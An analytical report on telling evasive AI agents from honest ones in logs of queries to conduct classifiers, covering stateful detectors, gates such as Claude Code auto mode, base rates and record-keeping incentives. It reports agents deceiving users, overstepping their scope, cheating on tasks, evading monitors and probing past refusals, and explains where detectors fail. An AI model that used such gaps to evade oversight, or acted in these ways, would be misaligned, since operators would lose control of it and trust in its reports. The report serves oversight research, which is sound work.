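Even clear evidence of purpose does not establish whose purpose it was. The model may tend to look for workarounds. The operator may have given it standing instructions to avoid approval delays, or the employee who wanted the goods may have asked it to keep the purchase away from finance. A supplier's web page could also contain hidden instructions for agents to split large orders, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Each of these could produce the same two log entries.

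*Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes a general limit on what outsiders can know. It conjectures that for anything an agent posts on its own, some private instruction could have produced the same post. Timing sometimes helps, because an agent that reacts to an event faster than a person could type did not receive its instructions after the event. But an operator could have written a standing instruction months earlier. The conjecture is about posts on a social network for agents, but it applies equally to queries sent to a shared classifier, because the classifier's owner cannot see the agent's instructions either.

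An investigator with access to the agent's full history can better identify what caused an action. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's task would still justify an action if outside text could supply facts but not directions. *AgentSentry* (2026) reruns the agent from a saved state with controlled changes, because the same action may follow from the user's request or from planted text. If the purchasing agent stops proposing a split once the investigator removes the supplier's page, the page was probably the cause.

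The history has to go back far enough. In one case from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), the main cause of an improper disclosure was an instruction stored in the agent's memory several steps earlier. The answer can also depend on the auditor's question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) introduces a test set in which different questions about the same action can have different sources as answers. For the split order, the employee's request may explain why the agent bought the goods, while the supplier's page explains why it bought them in two parts.

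There is good evidence that the model itself can be the source of the intent. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. It found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is plausible to read a query log as a sign of evasion by the agent.

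We cannot tell from the list how common such conduct is. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own evaluations because they seemed interesting, took 24 from public documents and received two from companies. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from logs. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on logs, although an agent that succeeded in doing so would be less likely to appear on the list.

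### From the agent's intent to the operator's

Finding the cause of a query does not settle who is responsible for it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the agent's coordinating software, the model provider and the outside tools as having separate authors of intent, but places ultimate responsibility for the service on the agent as a stand-in for its designer. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among those who develop the model, deploy it, build it into a workflow and use it, according to what each controlled. Even with a full record of an agent's requests, the owner of a system it probed can be unable to link them to an operator, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes.

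Ashton thinks that an algorithm's intent could be useful evidence of its owner's intent but would not prove it. Ashton also discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about simpler software. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer on the winning side had set that price nine months earlier, for use when market data was missing. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code. It found no proof that he had known the price would only ever be accepted by mistake, and it let the trades stand.

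That reasoning works when the operator wrote "split any order above the limit" into the agent's instructions, but not when the model composed the query itself, because nobody had that query in mind when they set the agent up. The operator's knowledge may then depend on what it learned later, for example by reading the log.

If 20 copies of a model each ask about a slightly different order, the combined log looks like persistent probing, even if no copy saw another's verdict and so none persisted after a refusal. If the copies work for unrelated operators, the pattern points to a tendency of the model, which is mainly a matter for its developer. If they all work for one operator, the operator may still have a legal problem, because courts sometimes combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company.

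## How are suspicious sequences of queries detected?

An operator whose agents send thousands of consultations a day can't read them all, so it needs software to pick out sequences for review. The main technique is stateful detection, which stores earlier queries and checks each new one against them. The purchasing agent's question about two $7,000 orders, for example, looks odd only when compared with the refused $14,000 order, and a detector that doesn't store earlier queries can't make that comparison.

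Researchers developed stateful detection to protect image classifiers. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a picture of a stop sign can send it thousands of slightly altered copies, keeping the changes that move the classifier closer to a wrong answer. Most of the measurements below come from this form of probing.

### The method step by step

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, set out the basic method:

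1. An encoder, a model trained to give similar inputs similar numbers, turns each query into a vector (a list of numbers).
2. The detector measures the distance between the new vector and each of the same user's earlier ones.
3. It averages the distances to the k closest earlier queries.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, it flags the query.

In symbols, where E(q) is the vector for the new query q, the qᵢ are its k nearest earlier queries and τ is the threshold:

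d(q) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖, and the detector flags q if d(q) < τ.

A simpler version counts the earlier queries within a fixed distance and flags the asker when there are too many.

To apply the formula to the purchasing agent, suppose the encoder produces only two numbers, the total cost in thousands of dollars and the number of orders. (The encoder Chen and colleagues used produced 256 numbers, without such obvious meanings.) Let k and the threshold both be 2. The agent first asks about some cleaning supplies and then about three versions of the $14,000 purchase.

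| Query | Vector | Distances to the two nearest earlier queries | Average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of $2,000 | (2, 1) | No earlier queries | None | No |
| One order of $14,000 | (14, 1) | 12, with only one earlier query | None | No |
| Two orders of $7,000 | (14, 2) | 1 and 12.04 | 6.5 | No |
| Three orders totalling $14,000 | (14, 3) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Yes |

The detector flags the second split but not the first. With k set to 1, it would also flag the two $7,000 orders, along with any honest agent that revised a plan once. The formula doesn't use the classifier's verdicts, so the result would be the same if the classifier had permitted every order. An agent that buys the same coffee for 30 branches and asks the classifier about each purchase would trigger the detector on its third query.

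Chen and colleagues used a k of 50 and chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order. Honest users often send related queries, so this test makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. They then ran two standard attacks on a classifier of small photographs. One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate this detector allows, because it needs 50 earlier queries and clears its memory after each detection.

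Both attacks still succeeded every time. The detector cancelled the attacker's account, but the test assumed that the attacker would open another, so detection meant that the attacks required more accounts but didn't prevent them. The bigger difficulty for consultations is that they may involve too few queries to detect. An agent looking for a way around a spending limit might need only three or four questions, and a detector that needs 50 queries would never flag it.

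### Two later designs

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is designed to detect a different kind of misuse, in which someone copies a model by training a substitute on its answers. For each query, PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same classification. An honest client's distances should form roughly a bell curve, whereas a program that generates queries at set distances produces spikes. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from a bell curve, but it needs about 100 queries before it can test for this.

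In tests on a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught every attack without a false alarm. On a model that reads road signs, it missed one of four attacks at a setting that produced no false alarms. A stricter setting caught all four but produced many false alarms on series of photographs taken while approaching a single sign, like those a self-driving car would send. Such queries are legitimate, and they resemble each other because the scene changes only slightly between them. An agent rechecking a plan as prices or stock levels change would produce a similar pattern. *D-ADD* (2025) also reports that PRADA is unsuited to detecting more general attempts to copy what a model does.

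Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is a detector designed for speed that can flag a query after a single similar one. It cuts an image into overlapping strips, converts each strip into a code that can't easily be reversed, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If a new image shares enough codes with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags it. Blacklight detected every attack in its tests, most of them within two to six queries. When it also rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded.

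Blacklight left text to future work, but similar fingerprints had already helped to find plagiarism and spam, so they should work for lightly edited consultations. Detecting fully reworded ones would require an encoder that compares meaning. Blacklight also compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, which is a bigger problem for a shared conduct classifier. Unrelated people rarely send almost identical photographs, but two honest retailers may well ask the same question about the same rule.

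These detectors must all trade missed attacks against false alarms. In the purchasing example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.2 would flag fewer honest agents but would also miss the three-way split. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved an upper limit on the share of attack queries that such a detector can catch in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The limit falls as the permitted false alarm rate falls and as the variants become more spread out. Their tests with up to a million images showed the same pattern. No choice of threshold removes the trade-off, but better encoders can improve it.

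### Adding the order of the scores

To reduce false alarms, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) supplements the similarity between queries with the classifier's scores, which are the probabilities behind its answers. Security camera footage contains many nearly identical frames, but their scores should vary without a trend. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores tend to drift in one direction.

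The detector first gathers runs of similar queries. Once a run reaches 15 queries, the detector applies a standard statistical test for whether scores in the run depend on earlier ones. It flags the run only if they do.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the new detector on sequences of 50 queries each. A hundred sequences came from five kinds of attack, and 300 were harmless: random images, copies of one image with random noise added, and camera stills. It flagged all 100 attacks and none of the harmless sequences, on both a set of small images (CIFAR-10) and a set of larger ones (ImageNet).

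| Detector, on ImageNet | Attacks flagged, of 100 | Camera sequences flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 100 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 |
| Similarity plus order of scores | 100 | 0 |

A second experiment hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The average true positive rate (the share of attack queries caught) rounded to 100% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The average false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, with a high of 9% for one attack. Blacklight's usual settings gave a false positive rate of 42% on ImageNet.

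The 6% false positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines the term in one place as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. With 7,000 harmless queries and one 50-query attack, the first definition would mean about 420 false flags and the second about three. The experiment with separate sequences is easier to interpret and gives better evidence.

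An operator could build something similar, because a conduct classifier could store a score with each verdict even if the agent sees only "permitted", "forbidden" or "unclear". But I doubt the improvement would carry over fully.

 

An honest agent that revises its plan after a refusal also bases each query on the last answer, so its scores would drift towards "permitted" just as an evasive agent's would. The order of the scores distinguishes agents that respond to the verdicts from those that don't, but a good agent should also respond to them.

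### Misuse spread over harmless-looking requests

Similarity detectors also miss plans whose queries don't resemble one another. For example, an agent that wants to avoid a manager's review might ask which orders managers see, how often a supplier may send invoices and whether deliveries can share a truck.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a test of whether detectors can spot harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. The researchers started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The detectors received requests derived from these questions and requests derived from questions that models normally answer, and had to tell the two apart.

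Judging requests one at a time worked poorly. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had a 60% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of these requests raised that to 76%.

Brown and colleagues then tried two ways of judging a user's history. A rolling window gives the classifier the user's most recent requests (fewer than 100). A buffer instead keeps the requests that looked most suspicious individually, up to 30, regardless of their age. A model evaluates these requests together to determine whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

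The rolling window worked well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful. It failed when most were ordinary, because the harmful ones had dropped out of the window before the classifier evaluated it. The buffer kept those requests, so the classifier could still identify some harmful users. Compared with judging single requests, using the buffer raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger model, Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests were rare.

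An operator could apply the buffer to a query log by keeping each agent's refused and unclear consultations for months and having a model read them alongside the latest one. That would help detect an agent that asks about each $7,000 order on a different day. However, the benchmark's users were artificial, because Brown and colleagues assembled each history by drawing requests at random. A real agent's requests are logically connected, which could make evasion easier to spot or make honest work look more like a plan. The method also assumes that the operator can trace all of an asker's queries to one identity.

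### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the gate in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. Riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go through a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. If the quick check flags an action, a slower check reasons about it and makes the final decision.

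The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could cause it to make a bad decision. A conduct classifier can't completely exclude the agent's own account, because an agent that consults it before acting can only submit a description of the action it plans to take.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.5% for the quick check alone. In a separate test of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the full system missed 17%, or about nine, and the quick check alone missed 6.6%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

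In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A purchasing classifier would have the same problem when it's unclear whether a manager's earlier approval covers a new order.

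When the system denies an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. This is the simplest form of stateful detection, because it counts denials without checking whether the denied actions are related. Three unrelated false alarms in a row would stop the agent just as three attempts at the same deletion would.

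OpenAI has a similar gate for its coding agent, Codex, and stops the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that in internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer. Nobody seems to know the best limit on denials, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, lists as an open question.

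Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study comparing auto mode with human approvers. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. At one point, a request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

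Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But these caveats seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests. If an operator sends many flagged query sequences to a human reviewer, the reviewer will probably miss a lot.

### Signals suited to consultations

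The plan, verdict, reason and later action recorded in a query log support four further signals.

| Signal | More suspicious | More innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plan changes or only its description | The refused $14,000 order returns as "routine restocking" | The agent cuts the order to $9,000 and asks again |
| Whether facts disappear between versions | The new query omits the total that led to the refusal | The new query omits the colour of the boxes |
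| Whether the agent acts after a refusal | It places the forbidden order | It sends the order to a manager |
| Whether the deed matches the description | It describes deliveries to two warehouses and sends everything to one | It buys what it described |

A detector could use the first signal by measuring how much two queries differ in wording and how much their plans differ (in goods, supplier, total and delivery sites). A large change in wording with no change in the plan would deserve attention, although an agent may also reword a question because the first verdict was "unclear". *From Denial to Detour* (2026) describes a similar defence, ClawSentry, which records what it has denied during a session and blocks reworded retries. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says it is an open question whether models retry a refused action in other words.

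The second signal depends on which fact the agent leaves out. If the total was the stated reason for a refusal, leaving it out is far stronger evidence of intent than leaving out any other fact, so a detector would need the reason as well as the verdict. None of the detectors above measures this. An operator could test it by giving the same refusal to agents instructed to be honest and to agents told to get approval by any means, then counting how often each group dropped the fact that caused the refusal.

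Researchers have studied behaviour after a refusal more directly, though mostly at gates. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that blocks agents' actions when they break a rule. When the system gave no explanation, the smallest model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, often repeating the same call. When the system explained each refusal, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, explanations also raised the number of denied actions that agents corrected from 34 to 48, for example by obtaining a missing confirmation. Much of the repetition therefore seems to come from agents not knowing what was wrong. A similarity detector would treat an exact repeat as the most suspicious query possible, even though repeating a query is a poor way to look for a loophole.

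*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on ordinary tasks under security restrictions. After a block, some agents retried, some took another route and some gave up. The restrictions appeared to the agents only as technical errors, so taking another route did not show defiance. But the differences between agents suggest that an operator should learn how a particular model normally responds to a block before treating its persistence as unusual. Refusals are also common in honest work. At the payroll company Gusto, according to Anthropic, about 10% of auto mode sessions included at least one refusal.

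The gate experiments can't show how often an agent would go ahead with an action that a consulted classifier had forbidden, because a gate stops the action.

For the fourth signal, *Approval Laundering* (2026) tested whether the actions Claude Code ran matched what had been approved, and the results varied widely between scenarios. The same check on consultations would have to allow for some differences, since a supplier may change a price or run out of stock between the verdict and the order.

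## How much does a flagged pattern prove?

A detector can catch most evasive agents, rarely flag an honest one, and still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. This happens when evasion is rare, because there are so many honest sessions that the small share flagged by mistake can outnumber the evasive ones it catches.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. It is simplest in odds form:

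odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds before the flag come from the base rate, the share of all sessions that are evasive. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the flag is to appear in an evasive session than in an honest one.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an operator's agent sessions is evasive. The odds that a random session is evasive are then 1 to 999. A detector flags 90% of the evasive sessions and 1% of the honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying the initial odds by 90 gives the odds that a flagged session is evasive, which are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. Only about 8% of the flags are therefore right.

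| | Evasive | Honest | Share that is evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged sessions | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged sessions with a second, independent signal | 540 | 300 | 64% |

The last row adds a signal that appears in 60% of evasive sessions and 3% of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 20. The signal might be that the agent left out the fact that had caused a refusal.

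Reducing false alarms would help this operator far more than catching the remaining evasive sessions. If the detector caught all 1,000 evasive sessions, 9% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 900 but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest sessions, 47% of its flags would be right.

Real flags can also be weak evidence of serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic had a model regrade Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found such harm in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. The other flags were not necessarily mistakes, since those sessions could contain milder harm or harm that the user had requested.

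### Why two signals from one log are seldom independent

The jump from 8% to 64% depends on the second signal being independent of the first, meaning that among honest sessions, it is as rare in the flagged ones as in the rest. That is unlikely when both signals come from the same log.

When an honest purchasing agent revises a refused order, its new query is a near-variant of the old one. The agent may also drop a detail while rewriting the question, and if the classifier refuses again, the agent will look persistent. All three suspicious signals would then come from one refusal and the agent's attempt to fix its plan, though a reader might count them separately.

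Suppose that the missing fact appears in 3% of all honest sessions but in 30% of the honest sessions that the detector flagged. Then about 3,000 honest sessions show both signals instead of 300, along with the same 540 evasive ones. The chance that a session with both signals is evasive falls from 64% to 15%. The second signal's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, because the relevant comparison group is the honest sessions that the detector already flagged.

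Evidence from outside the log is more likely to add information. A delivery record, for example, doesn't depend on how the agent worded its questions. The agent's written reasoning can also help, since Anthropic describes checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. A model may take an action that breaks a rule even if it hides its reasons, and its reasoning may reveal a purpose when its actions look harmless. Even these kinds of evidence can share an innocent cause, because an agent that misunderstood the spending limit would reason from that mistake and then make the wrong purchase.

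### Honest retries look like probing

Several refusals in a row look like probing, but an honest agent can collect them just by working for long enough. Take the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode. An agent that sends 1,000 harmless actions through such a gate can expect four wrongful denials. Now assume that the agent retries each time and that the gate denies each retry half the time. The expected number of runs of three denials is:

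1,000 × 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

So this honest agent would average one run per session, and about 63% of sessions would contain at least one. A single run would be enough for auto mode to stop the agent.

The 50% figure is an assumption, and for Claude Code it is probably too high. Anthropic says that a wrongful block leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another path. If the gate denied only 10% of retries, the agent would average one run every 25 sessions. If a retry were no more likely to be denied than any other harmless action, the average would be one run every 16,000 sessions or so. That rate seems too low, since a gate that wrongly blocks an action will often block a slightly different version for the same reason.

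Most sessions are also much shorter. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and an engineer at Gusto whose sessions last about twenty minutes. About 10% of Gusto's sessions contained denials. If all of those denials were false alarms, occurring at the 0.4% rate, a typical session would contain about 26 checked actions. Under the 50% assumption, fewer than 3% of honest sessions of that length would contain a run of three denials.

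The same pattern is therefore stronger evidence of evasion in a short session than in a long one. If 90% of evasive sessions of any length contained a run of three denials, the likelihood ratio would be about 35 for sessions of 26 actions but only 1.4 for sessions of 1,000. A fair detector would compare each session with honest sessions of similar length.

The problem could be worse for voluntary consultations. Anthropic measured its rate on ordinary actions, most of them routine, whereas an agent consults a classifier when it is unsure, and borderline questions should produce more mistaken refusals. If the classifier wrongly refused 5% of honest questions and half of the retries, an agent would average one run of three refusals every 80 questions.

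### The base rate depends on the model

The 1-in-1,000 base rate was invented, and measured rates of misconduct vary widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for two other models, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

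If these were the base rates of evasion, the same flag, with a likelihood ratio of 90, would mean very different things.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that a flagged session is evasive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% |

These percentages are not a sound basis for judging an actual log. A test can measure cheating only if it offers some way to cheat, so even the tasks Gray Swan calls ordinary include one, while a day of routine purchasing may not. Anthropic similarly advises caution about the rates from its own behavioural audits, because it was looking for interesting failures and often ended up with scenarios tailored to the models it was testing.

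A model could also cheat often without ever probing, or probe constantly and still obey the classifier's verdict. In one of the tracker's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It didn't need to send a classifier several versions of a question to do that.

The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the measured rate was 4.1%, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, the chance that a flag is right runs from 52% to 88%. The likelihood ratio of 90 might differ between models, since a model that often retries for honest reasons would set off more false alarms.

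### Real use, instructions and neighbours

Rates from real work are a better starting point. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model judge about 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Among other behaviours, it checked for monitor evasion, which means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Monitor evasion is closer to dodging a manager's approval than most cheating on tests. The judge found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

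At a base rate of 1.9%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 would be right a little under two-thirds of the time. Given a sample of that size, the true rate at Transluce could still be 1 in 2,000, in which case the flag would be right about 4% of the time. Zhang does not establish why the two collections differ, and warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. An operator that applied the public figure to its own agents could badly misjudge how much a flag proves.

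Instructions also change the base rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity challenges. They cheated in 33.0% of attempts with no warning, and in 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. An operator that adds a clear rule against split orders should therefore stop using the base rate from before the rule.

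How thoroughly an auditor looks for cheating may matter even more. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Starting from that rate, a flag has about a 21% chance of being right, compared with 98% when starting from 33.0%. Different models and test conditions may explain part of the gap between the two starting rates. But undercounting is a general problem, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

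An operator could measure its own base rate of evasion by investigating a random sample of sessions, including ones that no detector flagged. If evasion is rare, the operator would have to investigate many sessions. For example, if 1 session in 1,000 is evasive, a sample of 3,000 would contain three evasive sessions on average and would have a 5% chance of containing none.

The rate can also change within one operator's system, because agents learn from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran networks of 256 agents in which each could see its neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So a flag on one agent is a reason to suspect the agents that saw its work.

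Flags from agents in the same team are not independent evidence about the operator. If 30 agents send similar near-variants, the operator may have told all of them to, or 29 may have copied the first. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so a shared log of refused queries could spread the behaviour.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether an 8% or a 64% chance is enough depends on what someone wants to use it for. An investigator can look more closely at a case when the chance is well below 50%. A civil claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which courts usually refuse to define as a number. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer,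 which suggests odds of at least 10 to 1, or about 91%, though many people would want a higher probability.

| Standard | Odds needed | Base rate at which one flag with a ratio of 90 is enough | Likelihood ratio needed if 1 in 1,000 is evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to look closer | No fixed figure | Depends on the cost of looking | Depends on the cost of looking |
| More likely than not | Better than 1 to 1 | Above 1.1% | Above 999 |
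| Beyond reasonable doubt, if that means 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10% | 9,990 |

In the example with a million sessions, a single flag justifies only a closer look. About one in 12 flagged sessions would be evasive, compared with one in 1,000 sessions picked at random. But reading all 10,890 flagged sessions at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

If the second signal is independent, it makes evasion more likely than not. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take another independent signal with a likelihood ratio of about 6. Good outside evidence, such as an employee's message telling the agent to keep the purchase away from finance, could easily be that strong.

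A high base rate causes a different problem. If a model cheats in 62.8% of its runs, any given run is more likely than not to involve cheating, even before anyone reads the log. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Each spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against any one of them on that figure alone. The same objection applies to condemning a session because of the model that ran it. The rate may, however, be fair evidence that the operator was careless in choosing that model.

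The probability that the operator was behind the evasion is lower still, because an agent can be evasive without its operator causing it. If operators were behind half of all evasive sessions, a 64% chance that the agent was evasive would mean a 32% chance that its operator was behind the evasion.

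## Does recording questions deter honest ones?

An operator that wants to obey the rules may still avoid asking about them if its questions could later count against it. Whether it asks depends on how useful the answer is compared with the risk of having the question on record.

### A model of the decision

Suppose an action is worth $20,000 to an operator and has a 10% chance of being forbidden. If it is forbidden, the expected sanction is $150,000, a figure that already allows for the chance that nobody finds out. Acting without asking is worth:

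$20,000 − 10% × $150,000 = $5,000

The operator could instead have its agent consult a conduct classifier, which in this example is free and always right. The agent then acts only if the verdict is "permitted", so asking first is worth:

90% × $20,000 = $18,000

The answer is therefore worth $13,000. Suppose that being in the query log adds a 2% chance of an investigation that would cost the operator $700,000, even if it had done nothing wrong. That is an expected cost of $14,000, which reduces the expected payoff from asking to $4,000. The operator now gains $1,000 by acting without asking, but for that small gain, it does something forbidden one time in ten that the classifier would have prevented.

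The result depends on how doubtful the action is.

| Chance that the action is forbidden | Act without asking | Ask, no record | Ask, with record | Best choice with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12,500 | $19,000 | $5,000 | Act without asking |
| 10% | $5,000 | $18,000 | $4,000 | Act without asking |
| 20% | −$10,000 | $16,000 | $2,000 | Ask |
| 40% | −$40,000 | $12,000 | −$2,000 | Drop the plan |

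If questions aren't recorded, asking is the best choice in every row. If they are recorded, the operator asks only when the chance that the plan isn't allowed is between about 11% and 30%. When the chance is lower, it goes ahead without asking, and when the chance is higher, it gives up the plan without finding out whether it was allowed. In the last row, the plan would have been allowed 60% of the time.

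These figures are invented, and $700,000 is a lot to spend investigating a $20,000 purchase. If an investigation cost $70,000, the operator would keep asking until the probability of one reached nearly 19%. But operators act on the risk they perceive, and one widely reported case could make many of them overestimate it.

### Why taxpayers seldom ask for rulings

An advance tax ruling is close to a consultation. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction, and the tax authority gives a binding answer on how it will tax the transaction. According to the IMF's *Tax Law Technical Note* (2016), taxpayers can get such rulings in nearly all OECD countries.

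American taxpayers rarely use advance tax rulings. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 1,436 rulings from the IRS in 2007. In the same year, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 internal appeals. Advance rulings might have settled many of these disputes.

Givati's main explanation is that asking for a ruling attracts scrutiny. The IRS audited only about 1% of individual tax returns, but it examines every transaction submitted for a ruling. Some large companies faced an audit every year anyway, but even they could hope that the auditor would overlook a doubtful item, and requesting a ruling draws attention to it. The request also goes to experts at the national office, who make fewer mistakes than local auditors. Taxpayers prefer the less accurate auditors, because they can appeal unfavourable mistakes and keep quiet about the rest.

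Taxpayers commonly withdraw a request for a ruling when they learn that the answer will be unfavourable, but the officials responsible for examining their returns still hear what it would have been. Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers withdrew about 320 requests a year, roughly a fifth of the total.

The fee and the wait could also explain why rulings are uncommon. By 2007 a ruling cost $10,000 in fees and could take from three months to a year. Givati replies that rulings were already uncommon when they were cheap. In 1989, when the fee was at most $600, the IRS issued 3,920. The number stayed roughly level from 1993 to 2006 while the fee kept rising. As for the wait, an official usually indicates the likely answer within 21 days.

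Cost therefore isn't the whole explanation, but it probably matters more than Givati allows, since the number of rulings fell by 63% between 1989 and 2007. The IRS has also published its rulings since 1977, with names removed, so some taxpayers can find an answer without asking. Appeals also overstate how many taxpayers might seek a ruling, because many appeals probably concern sums too small to justify a $10,000 fee.

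Givati inferred taxpayers' motives from their incentives, without surveying them. A trade press article, International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say 'rulings have got a bad rep'*, offers some support, reporting that tax directors are shying away from rulings as disclosure rules expand.

For an agent, the price and the delay would almost disappear, since a classifier can answer in seconds. Fear of scrutiny would then be the main remaining reason not to ask. It should deter agents less than taxpayers, though, because an IRS official reads every request for a ruling, while nobody would read most entries in a query log.

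### Engineers told not to read patents

In the United States, a court can triple the damages against a company that infringed a patent willfully, which usually means the company knew about the patent. According to *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003), lawyers respond to this rule by reasoning that "it is generally better not to know". Stanford Law School reports that in a later survey by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, one of its professors, 37% of researchers in electronics and software had been told not to read patents.

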